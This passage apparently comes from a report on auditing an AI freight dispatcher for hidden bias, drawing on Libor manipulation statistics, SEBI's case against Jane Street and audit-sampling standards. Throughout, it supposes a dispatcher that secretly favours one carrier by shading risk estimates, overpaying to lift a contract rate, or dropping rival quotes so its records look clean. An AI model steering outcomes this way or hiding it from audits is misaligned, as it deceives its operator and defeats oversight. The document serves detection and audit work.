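Comparing depots takes less work, but the operator has to allow for differences in traffic and freight, just as a fair comparison of organ organizations has to allow for differences in donors. It also works less well for software because, unlike the 55 organizations, which have separate managers and habits, depots that run copies of one model may all share the same bias, in which case none would stand out.

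Both tests depend on a complete log. The operator should require a reason from a fixed list for every departure, recorded before anyone knows the outcome. Yu and colleagues found over a million more skipped offers only by searching the free-text notes under "other" for words such as "aggressive" and "open offer". Employees at 14 procurement organizations described how their employers obscured open offers, and several told the Times that they logged an offer only if it succeeded. Ashlagi and Roth confirm that the national data omit open offers that nobody accepted.

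In HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, which describes a hypothetical organization, surgeons transplanted 154 of the 156 organs allocated out of order, and the other two have no recorded outcome. The data exclude organs that were offered and never accepted, so the transplant rate was almost certain to be high and is weak evidence that allocating out of order rescues organs.

Even a complete log covers only departures from the ranking. If carriers A and B cost the same and the dispatcher gives A 51% of the loads, it hasn't departed from the ranking, so it doesn't have to explain its choices. The log also won't show a hidden preference built into the ranking itself, such as a secret rule in a model that approves loans.

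## The Libor interest rate: general anomaly tests against a model of the motive

The transplant organizations departed from a computed ranking and had to give a reason. Libor, once the world's most widely used benchmark interest rate, was calculated by its published formula every day, but the estimates that banks submitted for the calculation were biased. Some economists searched those estimates for anything unusual. Others worked out what a bank with a particular motive would submit and looked for that pattern.

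### How sixteen estimates became one rate

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each working day, every bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The US dollar panel had 16 banks. An agent ranked their submissions, or quotes, dropped the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the other eight. Contracts worth well over $300 trillion used the result, according to a UK Supreme Court judgment on two convicted traders, *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (Leggatt, 2025). Many were interest rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays Libor, so a higher Libor benefits the fixed-rate payer at the other party's expense.

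Suppose three banks quote 4.27%, one quotes 4.28%, seven quote 4.30% and four quote 4.32%. A sixteenth bank believes it could borrow at 4.30% but would profit from a lower Libor.

| The bank's quote | What happens to it | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30% | Counts | 4.30000% |
| 4.29% | Counts | 4.29875% |
| 4.28% | Ties with the fourth-lowest of the other quotes | 4.29750% |
| 4.20% | Drops out, and another bank's 4.28% counts instead | 4.29750% |

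A *basis point* is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the bank can lower the rate by a quarter of one. Dropping the extreme quotes limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because an extreme quote still pushes another bank's quote into the average.

Such small movements mattered because the sums were large. Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, quotes a Barclays trader whose desk had about $80 billion in contracts that depended on one day's rate. If those were three-month contracts, a full basis point was worth $2 million and a quarter of a basis point was worth $500,000. Most requests were probably worth less. In November 2005, a Deutsche Bank supervisor whose traders were due to receive one-month Libor on about $15 billion asked for a high submission. The bank submitted 4.295% instead of 4.29%, and the published rate came out at 4.29063% instead of 4.29%. That was worth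 roughly $8,000, but traders could ask again whenever their contracts came due.

Banks also had a reason to lie that was unrelated to their trades. Each bank's quote was public, and during the financial crisis a high quote made a bank look as if it was in trouble. On November 29, 2007, Barclays staff believed that 5.50% was the right figure for one of their quotes but settled on 5.30% to avoid standing out. That difference of 20 basis points is 40 times the half basis point by which Deutsche Bank moved its quote.

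### Searching for anything unusual

In spring 2008, the Wall Street Journal reported that several banks' Libor quotes looked too low given what investors were paying to insure those banks' debts against default. That August, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues circulated *LIBOR Manipulation?*, which extended the newspaper's analysis. The paper compared Libor with other short-term borrowing rates, and each bank's quotes with the cost of insuring its debt and with the other banks' quotes.

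Comparing Libor with other rates can reveal a large distortion. Youle reports that until August 2007, Libor quotes were 6 to 12 basis points above the rate that dealers bid for dollar deposits held outside the United States. Libor then fell 10 to 40 basis points below that rate and stayed there until 2011. But the financial crisis upset many normal relationships between interest rates, so the gap alone doesn't show that banks were lying. The comparison is also far too coarse to detect a trader's request that moved Libor by a sixteenth of a basis point.

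Between January 1 and August 8, 2007, the variance of the banks' quotes within a day was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and unusually low variance is a common screen for cartels. In *The Lessons from Libor for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing*, Abrantes-Metz and Sokol add that banks submitted their quotes under seal and yet moved to the same new number on the same day. They also argue that the market rated the banks' credit differently, so their borrowing costs should have differed at least slightly. The innocent explanation is that lenders saw little risk in any of these banks before the crisis. And as Youle points out, when 15 banks quote the same figure, the sixteenth can hardly move the average. So this screen flagged a period in which a bank acting alone could move the average very little, although a group of five or more could have moved it a lot.

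### Benford's law and a rate that stood still

Abrantes-Metz, Villas-Boas and Judge (2013), in *Tracking the Libor Rate*, looked only at digits. *Benford's law* describes how often each digit appears in many natural sets of numbers, such as the populations of cities. The probability that a number's first digit is $d$ is

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

which is 30.1% for 1 and only 4.6% for 9. A town that grows by a steady percentage each year shows why. It has to double to get from 10,000 people to 20,000, but it needs only 11% growth to get from 90,000 to 100,000, so its population starts with a 1 for much longer than with a 9. People who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern, and researchers therefore use the law to check for fabricated data.

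The law works best for numbers that range over several powers of ten. It fails for the heights of adults in centimeters, nearly all of which start with 1, and for interest rates, which can stay near 4% for years. Abrantes-Metz, Villas-Boas and Judge recognized this and used the second digit instead, for which the law gives

$$P(d) = \sum_{k=1}^{9}\log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{10k+d}\right)$$

or 12.0% for 0, falling gradually to 8.5% for 9. They measured the misfit with the chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected frequencies, each divided by the expected frequency. If the law holds and the days are independent, the statistic exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. For one-month dollar Libor from 1987 to 2005, it was 13.9. For some six-month windows in 2006 and 2007, it was 858.

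That figure is so large because the second digit was 3 on every day from September 2006 to July 2007. Libor was around 5.3% throughout, while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held its target rate at 5.25%. The statistic rose again to 380 for May to October 2008, when 68% of second digits were 4 and the Federal Reserve held its target at 2% for most of the period. Second digits therefore have the same problem as first digits whenever rates stay flat for a few months. Between August and December 2007, the statistic fell to 17.6, which is almost normal, even though the misreporting got worse in those months as the crisis began and Barclays started shading its quotes.

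Abrantes-Metz, Villas-Boas and Judge called their analysis exploratory but named manipulation or collusion as one likely explanation. The 2008 paper was more cautious, noting questionable patterns in individual quotes but calling the evidence "inconsistent with an effective manipulation of the level of the Libor". The journal version, *Libor manipulation?* (2012), found no positive correlation between the rank of a bank's quote and the cost of insuring its debt, although honest quotes should show one. Bonaldi's *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (2023) cites that version as a sign that misreporting was widespread.

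In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay $453 million over its manipulation of Libor between 2005 and 2009. Abrantes-Metz and Sokol then argued that any bank or authority that ran a statistical screen would probably have found the wrongdoing. That seems to overrate the screens, since Abrantes-Metz had run several in 2008 and doubted in her paper that anyone was effectively moving the rate. The screens helped prompt investigations, but they couldn't show who gained or distinguish a flat rate caused by collusion from one caused by a quiet market.

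### What a bank with a trading motive would quote

The economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle began with the motive. In the model they developed, which Youle's thesis sets out, a bank's payoff is

$$\pi = vL - \frac{\delta}{2}(q-c)^2$$

where $L$ is the published rate, $c$ the bank's true borrowing cost and $q$ its quote. The bank gains $v$ for each unit by which $L$ rises, so $v$ is negative for a bank that wants a low rate. The second term is the expected cost of getting caught, which grows with the square of the lie, and $\delta$ sets how steeply.

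While the quote is among the middle eight, moving it by one unit moves $L$ by an eighth of a unit, which is worth $v/8$ to the bank. The same move adds $\delta(q-c)$ to the expected penalty. The bank does best where the two are equal:

$$q = c + \frac{v}{8\delta}$$

Past the cut-off, moving the quote further no longer changes $L$ but still adds to the penalty, so the bank stops there.

Suppose a bank wants a low rate and its $v/8\delta$ is −1.5 basis points. As in the example above, the fourth-lowest quote among the other banks is 4.28%. If the bank's true cost is 4.30%, it quotes 4.285%. If its true cost is 4.29%, the formula gives 4.275%, but the bank stops at 4.28%. If its true cost is 4.27%, it can't lower the rate any further, so it has no reason to misreport. Any bank in this position with a true cost between 4.28% and 4.295% quotes exactly 4.28%, so quotes bunch at the cut-off. Quotes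 from banks that want a high rate bunch at the upper cut-off for the same reason. The test uses the point where the reward changes abruptly, as with a sumo wrestler's eighth win.

Real banks had to guess where the cut-off would fall. The model allows for this by multiplying $v/8\delta$ by the bank's estimated probability that its quote will count, which blurs the bunching. Some Barclays traders asked for quotes extreme enough to drop out of the average. In the model, this is wasteful if the cut-off is known, but makes sense for someone who isn't sure where it will be and cares little about the penalty.

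### Did the quotes bunch?

Honest quotes can also bunch near the cut-off. If JPMorgan and Citigroup have similar costs and JPMorgan's quote is often fourth lowest, Citigroup's will often be near the cut-off too. As a baseline, Snider and Youle fitted a statistical model that predicts each bank's quote from all the banks' recent quotes. In this model, Citigroup's quotes can follow JPMorgan's, but they can't follow those of *whichever bank is fourth lowest*. If JPMorgan's quotes move away from the cut-off and Citigroup's keep landing on the new one, similarity between the two banks can't explain the bunching.

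They applied the test to three-month dollar quotes. The table gives the share of quotes that fell below the lower cut-off by one basis point or less.

| Period | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2005 to Jul 2007 | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Aug 2007 to Aug 2008 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Sep 2008 to Jan 2009 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Feb 2009 to Sep 2009 | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Oct 2009 to Jan 2011 | 10.8% | 10.7% |

Many of the missing quotes were at the cut-off or just above it, as the model predicts. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in any period except the last. Quotes also bunched at the upper cut-off, which suggests that some banks were pushing the rate up while others pushed it down. A comparison of average rates would miss pushes that cancel out.

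The past quotes used to estimate the baseline may themselves be manipulated, in which case the fitted model treats some of the bunching as normal. Any operator who estimates a baseline from past decisions would face the same problem. Because of this weakness, Youle relied mainly on the sudden change at the cut-off, which the fitted model doesn't reproduce.

Rounding is a more serious problem. About 65% of quotes were whole basis points, so honest banks must often have tied with the fourth-lowest quote, and the test counts a tie as above the cut-off. The predicted quotes needn't be round, so they would tie less often. Some quotes would therefore appear to move from just below the cut-off to exactly on it even if no bank lied, especially before the crisis, when quotes were closest together. Youle chose the width of one basis point with rounding in mind, which probably reduces the problem but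 doesn't remove it.

The Barclays investigation provides better evidence for those early years. It found requests from traders dating back to at least 2005. The UK regulator checked about 100 of them, and the bank's quotes were consistent with the request about 70% of the time.

An operator can look for bunching wherever a decision depends on an estimate and a cut-off. Suppose the dispatcher may pass over the cheapest carrier only if it estimates that carrier's risk of a late delivery at more than 10%. A dispatcher that favors carrier A has a reason to raise its estimate for the cheaper carrier B from 8% to 11%, but not to 30%, which someone might question. Its estimates for B would then be scarce just below 10% and common just above, while its estimates for A would show no such gap. This pattern depends on the risk of getting caught, because a dispatcher whose estimates are never checked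 can write 30% every time and leave no bunching.

### Trading profit or looking safe?

A bank that wants to look safe has no reason to stop at the cut-off, because the market sees its quote whether or not it counts toward the rate. Bunching at the cut-off is therefore evidence of the trading motive. It doesn't show how far the rate moved, or how much of the movement came from each motive.

In a later chapter, Youle estimated the trading motive from changes in each bank's influence. When the middle quotes are far apart, a bank has more room to move the average, so one with a trading motive should shade its quote more. Youle treated each bank's wish to look safe as constant within a quarter, so it couldn't explain changes in shading during that quarter. He found that Libor was largely accurate before the crisis and that trading motives then lowered it by about 8 basis points.

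Bonaldi's model adds a reward for looking safer than other banks, which lowers all of a bank's quotes by the same amount. In the model, the trading motive has the most effect when a quote is likely to count toward Libor, so it changes the shape of the distribution of quotes and pulls the mean away from the median. To estimate both motives from quotes alone, Bonaldi assumed that each bank's true costs had the same mean and median, and that all the banks had the same average cost.

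He found that the published rate was below his estimate of the honest rate on every day he studied between September 2007 and December 2010. The gap averaged 22 basis points in the months after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In those months, banks' wish to look safe lowered their quotes by about 20 basis points on average, while trading motives moved most banks' quotes by less than 6 basis points in either direction.

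The assumption of equal average costs is doubtful, because a bank that really could borrow cheaply would look the same as one pretending it could. Bonaldi therefore repeated the analysis without it, using outside measures of borrowing costs. The wish to look safe was still the dominant motive after Lehman's failure, but its estimated effect was 15 points with one measure and 93 with the other. With the first measure, trading motives slightly outweighed the wish to look safe in 2009 and 2010. These results seem to establish the main motive at the height of the crisis but not the size of the distortion.

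When Bonaldi removed the banks' wish to look safe from his model, the estimated distortion ranged from 8 points downward to 4 points upward, broadly in line with Youle's result. So a model that includes only one motive can fit the data and still miss most of the distortion.

For the period before September 2007, when the bunching was strongest, Bonaldi estimates a distortion of only 0.6 points, and calls even that very weak evidence. The strong bunching is compatible with such a small distortion, because banks could have tried constantly to move the rate and had very little effect. The middle quotes were on average only 3.4 points apart between 2005 and early 2007, each bank's quote counted for an eighth of the average, and some of the banks' attempts canceled each other out.

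*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, which covers 2001 to 2012, also found evidence of both motives. As in sumo, the pattern was stronger among those the authorities later punished, and it disappeared after the investigations began in 2010.

### Where an acceptable judgment ends

The UK's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over Libor and its euro counterpart, Euribor. Juries convicted seven and acquitted 11, and two pleaded guilty. The case of Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup, occupied the courts longest. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal. Hayes admitted asking for quotes that suited his trades, but said he wanted only a favorable choice among rates at which the bank could have borrowed. By his account, if 1.23% and 1.24% were both reasonable and he needed a low rate, the submitter should choose 1.23%.

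A US appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2022 when it reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank employees, one of whom had made the request in November 2005. It held that a quote was not false if the bank could have borrowed at that rate, whatever the motive. Leggatt objects that under this test nobody could prove an inflated quote false, because a bank can always find someone willing to lend at more than the market rate.

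In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over Euribor. The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that a quote influenced by trading interests could not, as a matter of law, be genuine. The Supreme Court agreed with Hayes that there was usually a range of reasonable rates, but it treated a quote as a statement of the submitter's opinion, so a quote within the range was still false if the submitter didn't hold that opinion. A jury could treat a trading motive as evidence of this, but the judge was wrong to decide the question for them.

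In the ruling, Leggatt accepted that the definition of Libor did not allow a bank to consider its own commercial interests, and he found ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either trader. Cohen-Lask, writing in the New Law Journal, thought the judgment could lead courts to overturn many similar convictions.

Under the criminal law, then, a submission was an acceptable judgment only if the submitter believed the number. One Barclays submitter wrote to a trader in 2006: "I am going 90 although 91 is what I should be posting." Both figures may have been within the reasonable range, and no statistical test could have shown that this submission was false.

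An operator can get closer to that kind of evidence by making the dispatcher record its estimate of B's lateness before it learns which other carriers are available. If the estimate then rises whenever the alternative is A, but not when it is another carrier, the dispatcher is adjusting its judgment to suit A. A dispatcher that overestimates B's lateness from the start would pass this check, but the operator could still detect the error by sending some loads with B and comparing the actual delays with the estimates.

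## Jane Street in India: inferring purpose from linked trades

In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating a stock index. SEBI inferred the firm's purpose from linked trades, in which Jane Street lost money on bank shares and made much more on options whose value depended on those shares. It cited no message like the one in which the Barclays submitter wrote that his figure was false. Jane Street denies manipulation, and no tribunal has yet ruled on the accusation itself.

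SEBI set out its evidence in a 105-page interim order, which the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) reproduces in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The findings are provisional. SEBI issued the order without a hearing and asked only which explanation was more probable.

### How an index option rewards a move in the index

The Bank Nifty index follows the share prices of 12 Indian banks. A *call option* on it with a strike of 47,000 pays one rupee for every point by which the index ends above 47,000 on the day the option expires. A *put option* with the same strike pays one rupee for every point below 47,000. On January 17, 2024, the index ended at 46,064, so the put paid about 936 rupees and the call paid nothing.

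Someone who buys the put and sells the call has a *short position*, which gains a rupee for each point the index falls and loses a rupee for each point it rises. Traders describe its size by its cash equivalent, the value of the shares that would gain or lose as much. If the cash equivalent is $S$ and the index falls by a fraction $x$, the gain is about $Sx$. A crore is ten million rupees, and ₹100 crore was worth about $12 million in July 2025. A trader who is short by ₹32,115 crore gains about ₹321 crore if the index falls 1%.

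Such a trader has a reason to push bank shares down, and may be able to do it cheaply because the share market is much smaller than the options market. On that January day, the cash equivalent of the Bank Nifty options traded was 353 times the value of the bank shares traded.

### One day's trades

January 17 was Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options. The index opened 3% lower, which the press attributed to disappointing results from HDFC Bank. The firm then made the trades below, in which futures are contracts to buy or sell the same shares later at a fixed price.

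| Time | Bank shares and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought ₹4,370 crore | Added ₹32,115 crore to its short position |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold ₹5,372 crore | Closed part of the position and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Lost ₹61.6 crore | Gained ₹734.9 crore |

SEBI says the morning purchases held the index up. About 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options that day, and most of them relied on the index without trading the shares, so they paid too much for calls and sold puts too cheaply, with Jane Street on the other side. In the afternoon the firm sold the shares, which pushed the index down and made its options more valuable.

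The argument about purpose starts from the loss on the share trades. Jane Street accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of the banks' shares, and buying that much and selling it again within hours will usually lose money. SEBI quotes India's Supreme Court in an earlier case: "Nobody intentionally trades for loss." If the share trades made no sense by themselves, there must have been another reason for them, and the options gained 12 times what the shares lost. A fall of only 0.2% in the index, or about 90 points, would have been enough for the options to cover the loss.

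SEBI then looked for the same pair of trades on other days. It found 15 such days in all, every one an expiry day. Over those days, Jane Street lost ₹199.7 crore in total on shares and futures and gained ₹3,914 crore on options. Bad luck could explain a loss on one such day, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole series.

### Heavy trading near the close

SEBI alleges that on three other Bank Nifty expiry days, Jane Street traded heavily near the end of the day to move the closing price. Bank Nifty options pay out according to the banks' average share prices over the last half hour, so moving those prices then directly changes the payout.

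On July 10, 2024, the firm traded little in the banks' shares until 14:30. In the last hour it sold about ₹2,800 crore of shares and futures and accounted for more than 35% of trading in each bank's futures. Over the same hour its short position in options grew from ₹27,225 crore to ₹44,154 crore. It made ₹225 crore on options that day.

In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, NSE warned Jane Street to avoid large positions and this kind of trading. SEBI says the firm traded this way again on three days in May, this time in the broader Nifty index. On May 15 it bought more than ₹7,400 crore of share and index futures in the last two hours of trading. Its options position went from ₹17,126 crore short at the opening to ₹38,297 crore long at the close, so it now gained if the index rose.

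SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over ₹4,843 crore, about $570 million according to Fortune (2025). That is the firm's entire options profit on the 21 days. SEBI did not subtract the losses on shares, which it regarded as the cost of the scheme, or estimate what the options would have earned if the firm had not traded the shares.

### What a loss on one side can prove

Ordinary hedging also produces a loss on one position and a gain on another. A trader who has bet on a falling index through options may buy shares as protection. If the index falls, the shares lose money while the options make it. Over the 27 months that SEBI examined, Jane Street lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and futures and made ₹43,289 crore on index options. Those results alone are consistent with either hedging or manipulation.

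The direction and size of the trades are more informative. A hedge should offset the position it protects. On the morning of January 17, the share purchases offset only 14% of what the firm added to its short position in options. On the afternoon of July 10, the share sales added to the short position. A hedger already short by ₹27,225 crore would have bought shares. Jane Street might have been selling shares or futures that it held from earlier days, but SEBI doesn't report those holdings.

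The argument from losses also hardly applies to trading near the close, where the case depends on the timing and size of the trades. SEBI puts the losses for all 18 Bank Nifty days at ₹201 crore, which leaves only about ₹1 crore for the three days of late selling.

The way SEBI chose its days weakens the evidence too. It ranked all trading days by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, and kept the 19 that were expiry days. It studied these minute by minute and kept 17, then added one from its preliminary review. Because SEBI selected the days for their large gains, those gains can't count as a finding. SEBI acknowledges that it used profit only as an alert and says its conclusions depend on the trading patterns. But there were roughly 100 Bank Nifty expiry days in the period, and outsiders can't tell how often Jane Street traded the same way on the others and lost.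 The sumo study didn't have this problem, because it counted the crucial bouts that wrestlers lost as well as those they won.

### The defense: a gap between two prices

Jane Street says it was doing index arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In an August 2024 letter to SEBI, it said the trades served to "manage overall delta" (delta is exposure to moves in the index). SEBI dismissed this explanation as bland.

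Options have an index price built into them. Someone who sells a call for $C$ and buys a put for $P$, both with strike $K$, has in effect sold the index at

$$K + C - P$$

If the index level implied by option prices is above the actual index, an arbitrageur sells calls, buys puts and buys the shares, and profits when the two levels meet. Jane Street made these trades on the morning of January 17.

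SEBI's own data allow a check on the first eight minutes. At the end of the first minute, the 47,000 call cost 479.90 rupees and the put 144.90, so the options implied an index of 47,335. The table repeats the calculation for later minutes.

| End of minute | Actual index | Index implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
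| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

The last trades in the opening minute may be some seconds out of step, but the options at all ten strikes in SEBI's table imply nearly the same index level. At 9:15 that level was higher than any the index reached that day, so the options' buyers can't simply have been following an index that Jane Street had inflated. The 47,000 call then fell from 480 to 308 rupees while the index rose, although on SEBI's account a rising index should have made calls more expensive. For these eight minutes, arbitrage explains the prices better than manipulation does.

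Arbitrage doesn't explain the quantities. An arbitrageur buys about as much as it sells, but in those minutes Jane Street bought ₹572 crore of shares and futures in the six largest banks and added ₹8,751 crore to its short position, 15 times as much. Perhaps it couldn't buy shares faster without driving up their price, and held the rest of the short position as a bet that the options were overpriced, which is legal. But it built nearly three-quarters of that morning's short position after 9:22, when the gap had almost closed. The gap may have opened again later, but SEBI published no option prices for the rest of the morning.

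### Did the trades move the index?

SEBI measured Jane Street's influence by adding up the differences between the price of each of its trades and the price of the trade before. For ICICI Bank shares on the morning of January 17, the total was +1,653 rupees, and SEBI attributed −1,659 rupees to everyone else. These sum to the share's actual fall of 6 rupees, but each is larger than the share's price of 994 rupees.

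The totals are so large because they count the same small price difference repeatedly. Suppose a share can be bought at 994.10 and sold at 994.00. Jane Street buys at 994.10, someone else sells at 994.00, and this pair of trades repeats a thousand times. Jane Street's total is then about +100 rupees and everyone else's about −100, though the price hasn't moved. The measure is good evidence that the firm was willing to pay more to buy quickly, but it doesn't show how far the purchases moved the index.

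SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index in the last 45 to 60 minutes of trading on July 10. But according to its own tables, Bank Nifty futures rose from 52,283 to 52,312 while Jane Street was selling them, and eight of the 11 banks' futures that the firm sold also rose. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the appeal tribunal that the index's shares rose when the firm sold, which fits these figures. His argument isn't a complete answer, since prices might have risen further without the selling, and a failed attempt to push them down could still have had a manipulative purpose.

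### Records that would separate the two accounts

The most useful record would be the price gap between the options and the index for every minute of every expiry day, alongside Jane Street's trades. An arbitrageur should buy shares when the options are more expensive than the index, sell them when the options are cheaper, and stop when the gap closes. A manipulator's share trades should depend on which index move would benefit its options position, whether or not there is a gap.

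The order of trades within each second also matters, because arbitrage requires trading in both markets at almost the same moment, while someone who wants to mislead options traders has to move the shares first. If the buying propped up the price, the price should fall after the buying stops. SEBI could test this by comparing the bank shares that Jane Street traded heavily with those it traded little.

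Jane Street's software could provide more direct evidence. A rule for buying shares that takes the price gap as an input would support the firm's account. SEBI's account would be supported if the software buys more shares when a higher index would improve the prices at which it sells options, even with no gap. SEBI asserts that the firm and its "trading systems" were designed to reverse the morning's trades, but it infers this from the trades and cites no code.

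Jane Street's defense relies partly on earlier reviews. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports the firm's claim that neither the exchange, NSE, nor the regulator, SEBI, found evidence of manipulation when they first looked. SEBI began its inquiry in April 2024, after press reports of a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret Indian options strategy. NSE reported on the trading that November, and a SEBI team found evidence of manipulation in February 2025. The weight of the earlier reviews depends on whether they examined the share and options trades together, because trading in either market alone can look legal.

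### The appeal and a similar case

The appeal has so far been about access to records. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, the Securities Appellate Tribunal reserved its decision on whether SEBI must disclose more. Jane Street wants order logs with times, prices, quantities and the names of the other parties. SEBI replied that it had already provided everything it relied on, and that the names were irrelevant because it didn't allege collusion. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI also called the amount of data requested "absurd".

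The times seem clearly relevant, since they could show which market the firm traded in first. The names might also matter, because SEBI says small investors were misled, and the logs could show whether Jane Street was mostly trading with them or with other professional firms. SEBI told the tribunal its investigation was ongoing. Jane Street has deposited the ₹4,843 crore, which lifted its trading ban, but as of early October it had not resumed trading in India.

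In September 2026 SEBI brought a similar case against two related entities, alleging that they distorted prices by alternating their trades in futures, then profited on options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). They chose smaller, less heavily traded stocks, whose prices take less money to move. Because fewer other people trade these stocks, investigators should also find it easier to see whose orders moved the price.

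### When someone else collects the gain

Jane Street's losses and gains were both in accounts of one group of companies. If an AI system has a hidden objective, its operator might see only the loss, because the gain goes to somebody else.

Suppose the freight operator pays carrier A a contract rate that depends on the average price of the 1,000 one-off loads booked in the last week of each month. For 40 of those loads, the dispatcher accepts an offer $50 above the cheapest equivalent. This costs $2,000 and raises the average by $2. If A hauls 7,500 contract loads the next month, it earns an extra $15,000. An auditor who reviewed only the one-off loads would find a little waste and might reasonably ignore it.

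To find the link, the operator can list every payment that depends on a price the dispatcher can influence, then compare overpayments in the weeks that set those prices with overpayments in other weeks. It should measure each overpayment against the cheapest equivalent offer at the time, so that a shortage of trucks at the end of the month doesn't look like steering. The operator can also run a copy of the dispatcher on the same offers with A's contract changed to a fixed rate, a test SEBI can't run on past trades. If the overpayments stop, the dispatcher was responding to A's contract, but if they continue, it may just be bad at choosing offers.

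## Audit sampling: how many decisions to check by hand

Financial auditors rarely have time to examine every transaction, so they pick a few hundred and compare each with its supporting documents. An operator can check an AI dispatcher's decisions the same way. Suppose the dispatcher now serves a larger network, with 40,000 loads and €20 million of freight a month, and carriers A and B quote a price for each load. A reviewer looks up both quotes, confirms that both carriers could have delivered on time, and marks the decision as wrong if the dispatcher chose the more expensive carrier without good reason. At ten minutes a load, checking the whole month would take about 6,700 hours.

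### Finding at least one wrong decision

*Discovery sampling* sets the number of checks so that the reviewer will very probably meet at least one wrong decision if such decisions are common enough to matter. If a share $p$ of the decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen one is right with probability $1-p$, and $n$ of them are all right with probability $(1-p)^n$. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of missing the problem sets that probability to 0.05 and solves for $n$:

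$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of decisions wrong | Wrong loads in the month | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 400 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 2,995 |

For small $p$ the formula is close to $3/p$, so halving the error rate doubles the number of decisions to check. In the test that counts A's share of loads, halving the lean quadruples that number. Discovery sampling requires fewer decisions because a reviewer who can recognize a wrong decision needs to find only one, whereas a surplus of loads has to be larger than chance would plausibly produce.

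The US standard, *AS 2315*, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It gives an example close to the table's first row, in which an auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of deviations from a company's procedures and checks 60 items. The risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low if the auditor finds no deviations, but too high if there are two or more. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 contains no deviations only 4.6% of the time, but two or fewer 42% of the time. An operator who wants to tolerate one wrong decision in the sample and still conclude that fewer than 1% are wrong needs 473 checks instead of 299.

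The number of loads in a month hardly affects how many the reviewer needs to check. If the dispatcher handled 4,000 loads instead of 40,000, the reviewer would still need about 288 checks to find a 1% error rate.

### Giving every euro an equal chance

Sampling by load gives a €50 delivery the same chance of being checked as a €5,000 one. *Monetary-unit sampling* selects individual euros, and the reviewer checks the load each one paid for. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK edition of the international standard on sampling, recommends this method for directing effort to the larger items.

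The operator first sets a *tolerable error*, the largest total error it is willing to leave undetected. Here it is €200,000, or 1% of the month's freight, so the formula again gives 299 checks, which can be rounded to 300. The operator lists the loads with a running total of their cost and divides the month's €20 million by 300 to get an interval of €66,667. Then it picks a random starting point within the first interval, say the 21,400th euro, and checks the load containing that euro, the load containing the 88,067th, and so on. A €500 load has a 0.75% chance of selection, a €5,000 load has a 7.5% chance, and any load above €66,667 is always selected.

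Suppose the dispatcher wasted €200,000 on 40 unnecessary loads of €5,000 each, which made up 1% of spending but only 0.1% of loads. Selecting 300 euros of spending and checking the load each one paid for would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unnecessary load. Checking a random sample of 300 loads would have only a 26% chance.

A wrong decision usually wastes only part of the price. If each wrong load wastes 10% of its price, a total waste of €200,000 is spread over €2 million of freight, and the 300 checks should find about 30 such loads. To estimate the month's total, the reviewer multiplies each load's wasted share by the interval and adds the results, which gives 30 × 10% × €66,667, or €200,000. Both standards require such a projection because the errors in a sample are only a fraction of those in the accounts.

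### When every choice is defensible

These methods look for wrong decisions, so they can miss steering that consists entirely of right or nearly right ones. Suppose A and B quote within €2 of each other on 10,000 of the month's loads, and the operator regards either choice as acceptable. If the dispatcher gives A 6,000 of these loads and an even-handed dispatcher would have given it half, A gains 1,000 loads, worth about €500,000 in revenue, and the operator loses at most €2,000. A reviewer who checked all 40,000 of the month's loads would mark none of the 6,000 as wrong.

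Auditors call this *nonsampling risk*, the risk of missing something for reasons other than sample size. PCAOB's example is an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books, which can't reveal debts that the company left out. Similarly, if the dispatcher discards some of B's quotes before comparing prices, its records will show A as the only choice, and every sampled load will look fine. Under PCAOB's standard, the auditor would instead sample from a source that includes the missing items. Here the operator would start from the quotes that B sent and trace each one to a decision.

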